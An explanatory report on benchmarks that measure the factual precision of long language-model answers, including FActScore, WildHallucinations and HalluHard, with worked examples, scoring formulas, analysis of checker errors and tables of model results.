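# Long-form factuality benchmarks for language models: checking many claims against human ground truth

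## What a long-form factuality benchmark measures

A long-form factuality benchmark measures how much of a paragraph, biography or report written by a language model is true. Language models write false statements as fluently as true ones. Researchers usually call the false statements hallucinations, though some define the term more narrowly. They give a model a fixed set of questions, split each answer into single claims, check every claim against a source such as Wikipedia or the web, and report the share of claims that the source supports.

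Most of the difficulty is in checking the claims, because one answer can contain dozens and a careful person may need minutes or hours to check each one. So another language model usually checks them, and someone then has to measure how often that model is wrong.

### Short answers and long ones

Short-answer tests avoid nearly all of this. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), OpenAI's Wei, Nguyen and colleagues presented SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Each question has one stored answer, on which two people agreed independently. A grading model only has to compare each reply with the stored answer and mark the reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. The researchers read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on two. They estimate that around 3% of the test's items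 are faulty.

The prompt "Tell me about Marie Curie" has no single correct answer to store, because many different biographies would be good. A grader also can't simply mark a biography right or wrong, because it usually contains both true and false statements. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) reports that when ChatGPT at the time wrote about a person, each sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed statements that Wikipedia supported with statements that it did not.

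Failing every answer that contains an error would hide how much of each answer is correct. Min and colleagues give the example of two short biographies, one with two thirds of its claims supported and the other with a tenth, which would both score zero. The rule also gets harsher as answers get longer. If each claim independently had a 95% chance of being right, only about one in five answers with 30 claims would contain no errors.

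Still, measuring whole answers is useful because a single bad sentence may hurt a reader who acts on the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports error rates by claim and by answer for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. According to the chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 12.9% of claims from the older GPT-4o were wrong, and 20.6% of its answers contained at least one major error. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. The claim figures include minor errors and the answer figures do not, which narrows the gap between them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the share of answers with any error, using conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes.

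Wei and colleagues left open whether a model's short-answer score predicts its long-form score. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested this by asking 16 models for the same facts in two formats, as five separate questions and as a single long question that called for all five, on each of 600 topics. Almost every model did better on the separate questions. Within the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. These were small models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and a frontier model would surely get more of the facts right. But both formats asked for the same facts, so the gap between them cannot come from harder subject matter, and a model can have a fact available and still get it wrong in a long answer.

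### True to the world, or true to the document

Factuality is agreement with the world, or with a source that people trust about the world. A claim can also fail by departing from a document that the user supplied. Agreement with that document is called faithfulness, or "grounding".

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between factuality and faithfulness with a document that says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a user asks where the Games took place according to the document, a model that replies "Paris" is right about the world but unfaithful to the text. Conversely, summaries of unreliable documents are often faithful but false. *HalluLens* proposes reserving the word "hallucination" for departures from the input or the training data. Under this definition, a model trained before 2024 that names Tokyo as the latest host city is out of date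 but not hallucinating. Few other researchers use the word so strictly. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) adds a separate label, "Out-Dependent", for sentences that outside knowledge supports but the document does not, because annotators otherwise have to force them into "faithful" or "unfaithful".

In practice, the model that is better at one of these two abilities can be worse at the other. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on faithfulness to supplied documents and on short factual questions answered from memory. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% on the documents and 57.1% from memory, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% and 30.7%.

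Long-form factuality benchmarks test whether a model's claims are factually correct. The model normally does not see the source the checker will use, though some versions of the test let it search the web.

### One answer from start to finish

Suppose the question is "Tell me about Ilse Varnholt", and that Varnholt, who is an invention, has an article in an equally invented encyclopedia. The model answers:

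> Ilse Varnholt was a Danish botanist who taught at Aarhus from 1931. She catalogued the mosses of Greenland and won the Hartmann Medal in 1951. Her field guide to mosses is the most beautiful book on the subject.

The next step is decomposition, which splits the answer into atomic claims. These are short statements that each carry one piece of information and can be true or false by themselves. Decontextualisation replaces "she" and "her" with "Varnholt", so that it is clear whom each claim is about when it is checked alone. The praise for the field guide is left out because no evidence could settle it. This leaves eight verifiable claims, which are claims about the world that outside evidence could confirm or refute.

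The checker, usually a language model, then looks up each claim in the knowledge source, here the encyclopedia, and gives a verdict.

| Atomic claim | What the article contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Varnholt was Danish | "Danish botanist" | supported |
| Varnholt was a botanist | "Danish botanist" | supported |
| Varnholt taught at Aarhus | a career spent wholly in Copenhagen | unsupported |
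| Varnholt began teaching in 1931 | first post in 1931 | supported |
| Varnholt catalogued the mosses of Greenland | a description of the catalogue | supported |
| Varnholt won the Hartmann Medal | the medal | supported |
| Varnholt won the medal in 1951 | the year 1953 | unsupported |
| Varnholt wrote a field guide to mosses | nothing | unsupported |

The article supports five of the answer's eight claims, so its factual precision, the share of claims that are supported, is 62.5%. The other three are all marked "unsupported", though the article contradicts Aarhus and 1951 but neither confirms nor contradicts the claim about the field guide. The score also ignores omissions. If half the article is about a herbarium that Varnholt founded, leaving it out doesn't lower the answer's precision. The omission lowers its factual recall, the share of the facts it should contain that it does contain.

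The last step is to validate the checker against people. Two librarians check the same eight claims, using other sources as well as the encyclopedia, and find the field guide in a catalogue. Their verdicts serve as the human ground truth and give the answer a score of six out of eight, or 75%. The checker marked the true claim about the field guide as unsupported, which is a false rejection. If it had also accepted the false claim about Aarhus (a false acceptance), its score for the answer would have matched the librarians' even though two of its eight verdicts were wrong. The librarians' verdicts also depend on their sources. If they had used only the encyclopedia, they would have rejected the field guide claim too, and the checker would have appeared to make no errors.

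### FActScore

The procedure in roughly this form comes from FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023. Researchers who evaluate summaries had been breaking texts into small units of content since at least 2004, and researchers in automatic fact-checking had already split long claims into simpler ones. Min and colleagues applied the idea to whole answers from commercial chatbots and added a final score.

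FActScore defines an atomic fact (called an atomic claim in this report) as a short sentence conveying one piece of information. It grades atomic facts rather than whole sentences because grading a whole sentence requires either a "partly supported" label, on which people disagree, or a rule that fails the sentence for one unsupported detail.

For an answer *y* with a list of atomic claims *A<sub>y</sub>*, and a knowledge source *C*, the precision of the answer is

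$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

The bracket counts 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it does not, so the formula is just supported claims divided by all claims. The score of a model *M* is the average over the prompts *x* in the test set *X*:

$$\text{FActScore}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X}\,[\,f(M_x) \mid M_x \text{ responds}\,]$$

Here *M<sub>x</sub>* is the model's answer to prompt *x*. The score is averaged over answers, so a biography with ten claims counts as much as one with sixty. The condition "responds" excludes abstentions, where the model declines to answer or says it does not know. A model can therefore raise its score by abstaining on obscure people or by writing less. Min and colleagues knew this and recommended publishing the abstention rate and the number of claims alongside the score. Later formulas are designed to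 reward completeness as well.

The definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim counts equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these assumptions hold reasonably well there. Biographies are full of specific, checkable statements, and Wikipedia covers people well.

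Even so, the assumptions do not always hold. When two annotators labelled the same claims, they agreed 96%, 90% and 88% of the time, depending on which system had written the text. About 70% of the disagreements were over debatable claims, such as whether Chadwick Boseman, who produced one music video, was a producer. Another was whether Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. Wikipedia's article is titled "Gerhard Fischer (inventor)", but Fischer commercialised the metal detector and did not invent it. Contradictions within Wikipedia accounted for 5% of disagreements. For example, Wikipedia gives both 2008 and 2009 as the year the diplomat Tim Fischer's term as ambassador began.

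The assumption that every claim deserves equal weight looks the least natural. Annotators split one sentence about the singer Ylona Garcia into eight claims, including that Garcia had appeared in the programme *ASAP* and that *ASAP* is a TV show. These two claims counted equally, though hardly any reader of a biography of Garcia would care about them equally.

Min and colleagues argued that a statement should be judged against a source its readers trust, and they did not claim to measure truth as such. *FactCorrector* (2026) still defines support similarly, requiring at least one passage in the source to back the claim beyond debate. A true claim can therefore count as unsupported if the source is incomplete. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people, and found that three were true. With only 30 claims the rate is very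 rough, but some of the claims FActScore counts as errors are true but missing from Wikipedia.

### The human study of 2023

People did the labelling for the original scores. Min and colleagues sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages, spread evenly over five levels of fame and four world regions, and prompted three systems with "Tell me a bio of" followed by each person's name. Annotators corrected a machine-made list of atomic claims, and freelance fact-checkers then labelled each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. This cost about $4 an answer, so the same paper also offers an automatic estimator.

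| System | Answered | Claims per answer | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI (with web search) | 90.7% | 40.8 | 71.5% |

Irrelevant claims have a surprisingly large effect on these numbers. Many of them follow from an earlier error. For example, if Garcia never appeared in a certain programme, the claim that the programme is a TV show is irrelevant to the biography. The published label shares imply that irrelevant claims stayed in the denominator, which lowered the scores. Excluding them would give roughly 49%, 65% and 85%. The ranking would stay the same, but PerplexityAI, which often copied off-topic search results, would score considerably higher.

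ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. PerplexityAI's precision also fell by half, even though it uses web search. A FActScore therefore depends partly on which people are on the list, and the same model would score much higher on a list of film stars.

Precision also fell towards the end of an answer for all three systems. Min and colleagues suggested that this was because biographies open with facts that are common in the training data, such as nationality and profession, and because early mistakes lead to later ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested GPT-4o on the same 183 names, using an automatic checker. Precision was 94.5% when they asked for 100 words and 90.5% when they asked for 500. They then falsified the first sentence of each biography and had the model continue.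 The remaining sentences were about as accurate as before (91.2%, against 90.8% with the original opening), which is evidence against early mistakes causing later ones. They attribute the decline to the model running out of facts it can state reliably and moving on to less reliable ones.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that errors cluster, with accuracy dropping from 45% to 24% after three errors in a row. But a model that knows little about a topic will make several errors in a row whether or not one causes the next. The falsified openings are better evidence on whether one error causes another, at least for GPT-4o.

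These scores are now out of date. By August 2025 OpenAI was reusing FActScore's biography prompts, with its own model o3 as a checker that could browse the web. The charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* show that gpt-5-thinking got 1.0% of claims wrong with web search and 3.7% without. These rates can't be converted into scores comparable with ChatGPT's 58.3%, because the checker had changed from a person using Wikipedia to a model using the whole web, and some claims that failed in 2023 would have passed under the new check.

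## How WildHallucinations was built and what it found

FActScore's questions were all about people, and its evidence all came from Wikipedia. Chatbot users also ask about cameras, software libraries and driving schools, and Wikipedia has no article on many of these. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *WildHallucinations*, kept FActScore's procedure but took the subjects of the questions from real conversations and the evidence from the web. They put the same question to 15 models and collected 118,785 answers. These contain roughly 3.3 million claims, far too many to label by hand. (This is Wenting Zhao's group, not the group under another Zhao that varied the length of GPT-4o's biographies.)

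### Names from real conversations

The names come from WildChat, a log of one million conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots. Zhao and colleagues extracted the names of people, places, products and other things, which they call entities, and asked every model to describe each one instead of answering the questions in the log. A description of one entity is easier to check objectively than an answer to an open question, and researchers can collect documents about the entity in advance. Zhao and colleagues also argue that a model has to know about the entities in a question before it can answer factually. That knowledge seems necessary, but it isn't enough, because a model could describe GraphQL, one of the entities, accurately and still give false advice about a GraphQL query.

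GPT-3.5 extracted proper nouns from users' English, non-toxic messages. It sometimes picked common nouns too, so GPT-4o checked every name. GPT-4o then removed names with more than one meaning, because a claim that is false of one John Smith may be true of another. Zhao and colleagues inspected 100 of the remaining entities by hand and found all of them unambiguous. Some ambiguous names still seem to have got through, since one entity in their error analysis is listed only as "Dongmei", a common Chinese given name.

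GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested. If it failed to recognise an obscure name as a proper noun, the name was left off the list, so the list may lean slightly towards things that GPT-4o's training data covered. Zhao and colleagues did not test for this.

Zhao and colleagues sorted the entities into 20 categories taken from the Wolfram Language, a programming language with built-in data on many subjects. The largest categories are people, culture and entertainment, and computing, while the sciences have the fewest entities. The entities range from Nigeria and the Vietnam War to the Dentaverse podcast and a beer called Lunatic Fridge IPA.

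### A fixed set of web pages

For each entity, Zhao and colleagues scraped the top ten Google results and used the text as the knowledge source. They discarded pages that failed to load or were behind a paywall. They also excluded seven sites that require a login, including Reddit, YouTube and LinkedIn. They removed any entity that had no pages left.

This left 7,917 entities. The abstract gives 7,919, and 118,785 is exactly 15 times 7,919, so two entities probably dropped out late. The difference is too small to matter for any score.

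Entities have an average of 6.1 web pages and about 70,000 tokens of text each (a token is a word or part of a word). The standard deviation is more than 460,000 tokens, so a few entities must have enormous amounts of text, and the typical one probably has far less than the average.

Storing the pages allows researchers to check every model against the same evidence and others to repeat the check. But the pages become outdated, so if a newer model correctly describes a later event, the text from 2024 will not support the claim.

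Zhao and colleagues report that 52% of the entities have no Wikipedia page, which is their main argument for using the web. The figure is probably a little too high because, according to Zhao's dataset card for *WildHallucinations*, the data record only whether any of the stored text came from wikipedia.org. If an entity has a Wikipedia article that ranked eleventh on Google, it counts as having none.

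### The prompt, the check and the phrase list

Each model received the prompt "In a paragraph, could you tell me what you know about [entity]?" Answers could be up to 512 tokens long, or 1,024 for Cohere's Command R models, whose tokens are shorter. Zhao and colleagues sampled one answer per entity at temperature 1, which leaves enough randomness in the wording that a second run would have given somewhat different answers.

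The check follows FActScore and uses passages from the stored pages as evidence. Zhao and colleagues do not name the models that split the text into claims and judged them, which makes their exact scores hard to reproduce.

WildHallucinations reports two scores. WildFActScore is factual precision, averaged as in FActScore, so a model can raise it by abstaining. Trivial claims such as "the University of Cambridge is a university" also inflate it. Zhao and colleagues therefore added WildFActScore-Strict, which gives an answer 1 if the source supports every claim in it, and 0 if any claim is unsupported or the model abstains.

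Both scores depend on recognising abstentions. Zhao and colleagues read 100 answers from each model and compiled about 30 phrases that signal an abstention, such as "I apologize," and "I'm not familiar with". A short program searches the answers for these phrases.

The program detects abstentions crudely. It counts any answer containing "provide more" as an abstention, presumably to catch requests for more context, but this would include an answer about a charity set up to provide more housing. The published code also lacks a comma between "I am sorry" and "Sorry", so Python joins them into "I am sorrySorry", a phrase no answer is likely to contain. These errors probably affect few answers, but abstention decides which model ranks first, and Zhao and colleagues do not report how often the program is wrong.

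### Scores of the 15 models

All 15 models date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. The scores still show how the benchmark behaves.

| Model | Web search | Answered | Claims per answer | Precision, all entities | Precision, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | no | 72.6% | 27.1 | 93.4% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o | no | 95.5% | 26.7 | 92.3% | 88.2% |
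| Claude 3 Opus | no | 84.2% | 28.4 | 92.1% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | no | 88.1% (doubtful) | 30.3 (doubtful) | 91.6% | 90.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | no | 96.9% | 21.8 | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | no | 88.1% | 30.3 | 87.0% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no | 87.0% | 22.8 | 86.7% | 78.2% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | no | 95.3% | 24.9 | 86.1% | 75.6% |
| Command R+ | yes | 97.2% | 27.2 | 85.6% | 78.1% |
| Command R | yes | 99.6% | 25.8 | 85.4% | 76.8% |
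| Sonar-Large | yes | 97.7% | 40.9 | 85.2% | 78.4% |
| Sonar-Small | yes | 97.9% | 44.9 | 83.5% | 77.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | no | 96.7% | 35.6 | 83.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | no | 91.0% | 27.4 | 78.6% | 67.1% |
| Mistral-7B | no | 99.1% | 30.1 | 75.1% | 58.9% |

The two doubtful figures for Gemini 1.5 Pro match those for Llama-3-70B to the second decimal place, which looks like a copying error. The other 14 models used between 4.8 and 5.7 tokens per claim, while Gemini 1.5 Pro would have used only 3.8 if its figures were correct.

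Zhao and colleagues give separate scores for the five categories with more than 500 entities. The models differed most on people, where precision ranged from 59% to 94%, compared with 85% to 94% for geographic entities. Thirteen of the 15 models did worst on people. A ranking from this benchmark therefore depends heavily on how many of its entities are people, which depends on what WildChat's users talked about.

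### Why Claude 3 Haiku came first

The two exceptions, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus, did worst on finance and abstained more than any other model. Of the five categories, Haiku did best on people, as one would expect if it abstained on those it had little information about.

Haiku had the highest overall precision, 93.4%, but answered for only 72.6% of the entities. GPT-4o had a precision of 92.3% and answered for 95.5%. To compare the models on equal terms, Zhao and colleagues used the 5,891 entities that all of the top five models had answered for.

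| Model | Precision on shared entities | Strict score on shared entities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.1% | 39.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 93.7% | 39.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 93.7% | 33.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 93.4% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.9% | 34.5% |

GPT-4o came first on these entities. Its precision rose by almost three points, while Haiku's hardly changed because Haiku had already left out most of the difficult entities. The published averages imply that GPT-4o's precision was about 83% on the roughly 1,670 other entities it answered for. Answers like these, which Haiku mostly avoided, lowered GPT-4o's overall average.

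The number 5,891 does not fit the other figures, though. If Haiku answered for 72.6% of the entities, it answered for about 5,750, and the number that all five models answered for cannot be higher than that. Perhaps the phrase list changed between the two counts. The discrepancy is only about 140 entities, so the abstention explanation probably still holds.

On the full list, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 had the highest strict scores, about six points ahead of the next models. The strict score penalises Haiku for both its errors and its abstentions. Like any all-or-nothing rule, it also favours short answers. GPT-3.5 and Haiku had the same precision on the shared entities, but GPT-3.5 generally makes about five fewer claims per answer, and its strict score was almost six points higher.

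Neither score is a good guide to which model to use. Someone asking about an obscure podcast may well be better off with a refusal from Haiku than a paragraph from GPT-4o in which one claim in six lacks support. But the strict score ranks the refusal no higher than the paragraph, and the precision score excludes refusals.

### Rare names and missing Wikipedia pages

Zhao and colleagues estimated how rare each entity is from the perplexity of its name, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model. They used Llama-3-8B to calculate it, sorted the entities into six groups by perplexity, and compared the strict scores of eight models. Models without web search did much worse on the rarer names, with the largest drops for Mixtral-8x22B and Claude 3 Opus. The scores of models with web search dropped less.

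Perplexity is a rough proxy for rarity. For example, "Novaseq6000" is an unlikely string of characters, but it names a widely used DNA sequencer. The strict score also mixes errors with abstentions. Opus abstained on 16% of all entities, and if these were mostly rare ones, part of its drop came from refusals rather than false statements.

All eight models had lower strict scores on entities without a Wikipedia page, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had the largest drops. The training data may contain less about these entities, or the checker may have had less evidence. If the stored pages about a small company omit its founding year, a correct year in the answer counts as unsupported, and one unsupported claim turns a strict score of 1 into 0. The Command R models could search the web, and their scores fell too, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. To separate the two explanations,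 someone would have had to check claims about both kinds of entity by hand, using sources beyond the stored pages.

### The small effect of web search

The four models with web search had precisions between 83.5% and 85.6%, lower than several models without it, even though the benchmark's evidence comes from Google.

Most surprisingly, Sonar-Large scored below Llama-3-70B on both measures, even though Perplexity built it on Llama-3-70B and added search. The comparison is imperfect because Sonar-Large answered for 97.7% of the entities and Llama-3-70B for 88.1%, so Sonar-Large's precision includes harder entities. Its answers also contained about ten more claims, which lowers the strict score.

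Zhao and colleagues made a better comparison by switching search off in the same four models. Search had slightly raised the strict scores of three of them, but Sonar-Large did better without it.

To find out why, they examined 119 unsupported claims by Command R and Command R+, covering 50 entities. (They could not do the same for Sonar, because Perplexity does not provide the pages that its models retrieve.)

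| Cause | Share of unsupported claims |
|---|---|
| The model had the right page but departed from it | 43.7% |
| The checker was wrong | 27.7% |
| Web pages contradicted each other | 17.6% |
| The model retrieved irrelevant pages | 4.2% |
| The claim was an opinion | 3.4% |
| The information was out of date | 0.8% |

The shares add up to 97.5%, which leaves three of the 119 claims without a category. Errors came far more often from misreporting a relevant page than from finding the wrong pages, which was rarely the problem. In one example, the page said that the programmer Mario Zechner began a framework called AFX in 2009, but the model wrote that his later framework, LibGDX, dated from that year.

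The checker made some surprising errors, such as rejecting the claim that the Canon EOS R3 camera has a touch screen with 4.2 million dots when the page gave the figure as 4,200,000.

The contradictory pages are a problem for the whole design, because FActScore's assumption of a consistent source often fails on the web. For example, either Command R or Command R+ described Dongmei Zhang as a deputy managing director at Microsoft Research Asia. One page agreed, but another gave the title as assistant managing director, so the claim counted as unsupported. Without the checker's errors, the contradictions, the opinions and the three unexplained claims, only about half of the 119 claims remain as clear mistakes by the models. The small benefit of web search may therefore be partly an effect of how the benchmark checks claims.

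### How often the checker was wrong

Zhao and colleagues also tested the checker on models without web search. For 50 random entities, they reviewed every claim by Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B that the checker had marked as unsupported. Between 19% and 27% of these claims were not mistakes. Sometimes the checker had failed to retrieve the supporting passage, and sometimes it had the passage but misjudged the claim.

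| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the supporting passage | 11.1% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Misjudged the passage | 14.8% | 8.3% | 11.1% |
| Total not mistakes | 25.9% | 19.4% | 26.7% |

These results allow a rough correction. The checker marked 7.7% of GPT-4o's claims as unsupported. If 19.4% of those were not mistakes, the share of real mistakes is

$$7.67\% \times (1 - 0.194) \approx 6.2\%$$

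and GPT-4o's precision rises from 92.3% to 93.8%. The same correction takes Haiku from 93.4% to 95.1% and Llama-3-70B from 87.0% to 90.5%.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the checker's errors affect the models about equally. The shares in the table are roughly equal, but the effects on the scores are not, because a model with more unsupported claims gets a larger correction. Llama-3-70B gains 3.5 points and GPT-4o only 1.5, so the gap between them shrinks from 5.3 points to 3.3. The order of the three models stays the same.

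The review was also small. Zhao and colleagues report percentages without claim counts, but 19.44% matches 7 claims out of 36, 14 out of 72, or a larger multiple. With samples of that size, the true share for GPT-4o could easily be 12% or 28%, and the differences between the three models could be due to chance.

The more serious gap is that nobody reviewed the claims that the checker had marked as supported. The review could find false rejections but not false acceptances. Write *u* for the share of claims marked unsupported, *r* for the share of those that are not mistakes, and *a* for the share of supported claims that are in fact false. A model's real error rate is then

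$$e = u(1-r) + (1-u)\,a$$

Zhao and colleagues measured *u* and *r*, but the 6.2% for GPT-4o assumes that *a* is zero. Because the checker marked 92.3% of GPT-4o's claims as supported, even a small *a* would noticeably raise the error rate. An *a* of 1.6% would cancel the correction, and an *a* of 5% would put GPT-4o's real error rate at 10.8%, above the 7.7% that the benchmark reports.

So the review does not establish whether the published scores are too low or too high. Zhao and colleagues rely partly on FActScore's earlier finding that its automatic scores agree well with human ones. But Min and colleagues made that comparison on biographies checked against Wikipedia, and the web has more noise and contradictions. Reviewing a few hundred supported claims would have been the most useful addition to the validation, though tedious because most of them would have been true.

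### Limits, updates and later use

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that web pages can be wrong, biased or out of date, which can lead the checker to reject a true claim or accept a false one. The benchmark also covers only English, and its entities reflect the interests of WildChat users.

The WildHallucinations team planned to update the benchmark regularly as WildChat grew, but Zhao's dataset card still lists the original 7,917 entities. Other researchers have kept using the list and the stored pages, usually with their own checkers.

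*LoGU* (2024) used WildHallucinations as one of three question sets for teaching models to express uncertainty in long answers. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. They trained on 80% of the entities and held out 792 for testing, with GPT-4o grading each sentence against the stored pages. For Llama-3-8B, the mean squared gap between confidence and measured accuracy fell from 10.8 to 5.7, on a scale where 100 is the worst. Testing such a model on the full list would now mostly cover entities it was trained on.

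Scores from different papers cannot be compared when the checker changes. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) counted 47.6% of the claims made by Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, as incorrect. In 2024, only 21.4% of the claims made by Llama-3-8B, which is a year older and about the same size, were unsupported. These figures do not establish that Qwen3-8B is twice as unreliable, because the claims were checked differently. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 extract the claims with their own prompt and GPT-4.1-mini judge them against ten 100-word chunks, which for many entities are a small part of the stored pages.

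Comparisons within their study are safer because they used one checker throughout. After training that rewarded answers only if they contradicted none of the retrieved documents, the rate fell to 29.2% for Qwen3-8B and from 50.5% to 28.9% for Qwen3-4B.

In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) used the WildHallucinations entities to test whether fact-checking methods can detect false claims from a model's internal signals, without searching for evidence. Llama 3.1-8B wrote the answers, and the larger Llama 3.1-70B labelled each claim as true or false. No person checked the claims, so a method that reproduced the larger model's mistakes would score higher than one that avoided them.

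## Other question sets and how current models score

Without web search, OpenAI's GPT-5 models got about 1% of their claims wrong on LongFact in August 2025. GPT-5-thinking, also without web search, had an error rate of 64.8% on HalluHard in February 2026. HalluHard asks about harder subjects, requires a source for every factual statement, and counts even a true statement as an error if the source does not support it. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites the LongFact figure as a reason for building a harder test.

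### Prompts from models and prompts from users

Researchers at Google DeepMind published LongFact in 2024. GPT-4 wrote its 2,280 prompts, which cover 38 topics, and its checker searches Google for evidence. LongFact extended FActScore's method beyond biographies, but Fan and colleagues point out that the web covers most of its subjects extensively. The checker's own mistakes also matter when a model's measured error rate is only 1%, because a checker that wrongly rejected one true claim in a hundred would give the same score to a model that made no errors.

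FactBench, also from 2024, has about 1,000 prompts on 150 topics, taken from a log of real conversations with chatbots. Its checker searches the web and can label a claim undecidable. The prompts are ones that had drawn the most incorrect or unverifiable statements from models, so someone who asks a chatbot ordinary questions would probably see fewer errors than a FactBench score suggests.

FactRBench (2025) measures both precision and recall. To measure recall, it uses reference facts collected from answers by strong models and by people, and counts how many of them a new answer includes. Larger models in the same family did better on both measures, but high precision did not always come with high recall.

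VeriScore (2024) tested 16 models on several kinds of writing, including biographies and long answers to questions, and checked only the verifiable claims, using Google Search. A model's score on biographies did not necessarily predict its score on question answering, so a ranking from FActScore may not hold for other uses.

### How HalluHard works

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, which domain experts reviewed.

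| Domain | Questions | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 250 | 200 from an existing set of legal questions, 50 that a model wrote from past California bar exams |
| Research | 250 | GPT-5-mini wrote them from abstracts of papers published up to 2023 |
| Medical guidelines | 250 | GPT-5-mini wrote them from guidelines available before 2023 |
| Coding | 200 | An earlier study's method, applied to Python, Scala, R and Elixir |

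Half of the research papers had between 5 and 30 citations, and the other half had more than 1,000. The papers with few citations make it harder for a model to answer from widely repeated information.

After the tested model answers an opening question, a second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. The tested model has the earlier conversation in its context when it answers each follow-up. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

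For questions in law, research and medicine, a model extracts the atomic claims that have a citation, and Fan and colleagues sample five from each answer. The checker, GPT-5-mini, searches the web in up to five rounds and stops once it judges the evidence sufficient. It can open whole pages and PDFs, while LongFact's checker gets only Google's short snippets. It then selects up to about 1,500 words of relevant text and judges separately whether the reference is real and correct and whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination.

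One model wrote that SimpleQA, OpenAI's short-answer test, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper it cited exists, but OpenAI deliberately chose questions whose answers should not change over time. A checker that only checked that the paper exists would have missed the error.

The citation requirement makes the claims easier to check, but the score excludes false claims that have no citation and penalizes true claims that have the wrong one. A hallucination rate of 30% therefore does not mean that 30% of what the model wrote was false.

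Code rarely comes with citations, so the checker checks each coding answer as a whole. An answer counts as a hallucination if it contains an invented package, import or function call, such as importing `dataframe` from NumPy, which has no such function. The coding score is a percentage of answers, while the other three scores are percentages of claims. HalluHard's headline figure averages all four, although the two kinds of percentage measure different things.

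To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions from each of the first three domains and all 200 coding questions. The published scores therefore come from 500 of the 950 questions. For each model, they cover at most 1,500 claims per domain and 600 coding answers.

### HalluHard's results, with and without search

These are hallucination rates from February 2026, at each model's default reasoning effort. Stronger models have come out since.

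| Model | Web search | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | yes | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | yes | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | no | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | no | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | no | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
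| GPT-5-thinking | no | 46.9% | 87.3% | 83.8% | 41.2% | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | no | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% | 76.8% |
| Kimi-K2-thinking | no | 70.0% | 93.5% | 95.0% | 61.8% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | no | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% | 85.1% |

Web search helped overall. Excluding coding answers, it reduced the average (lower is better) from 71.5% to 30.6% for Opus and from 60.9% to 45.7% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Most of the improvement came from research and medicine.

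The rate of faulty answers rose with search in two cases. GPT-5.2-thinking went from 33.5% to 35.6% on legal questions, and Opus went from 25.7% to 29.0% on coding, which is about 20 more faulty answers out of 600. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, especially since errors within one conversation are likely to be related, so they are weak evidence that search increases errors in those domains.

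Search made much less difference in WildHallucinations than in HalluHard. WildHallucinations tested older models, but HalluHard's design also favors search, because a model without it has to remember a fact's source as well as the fact, instead of copying a link. In HalluHard's research domain, search reduced the share of claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus.

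The remaining failures are claims with a sound reference that does not support what the model wrote. Subtracting the reference failures from all failures gives their number:

| Research questions | Sound reference | Of these, claim not supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 71.9% | 66% |
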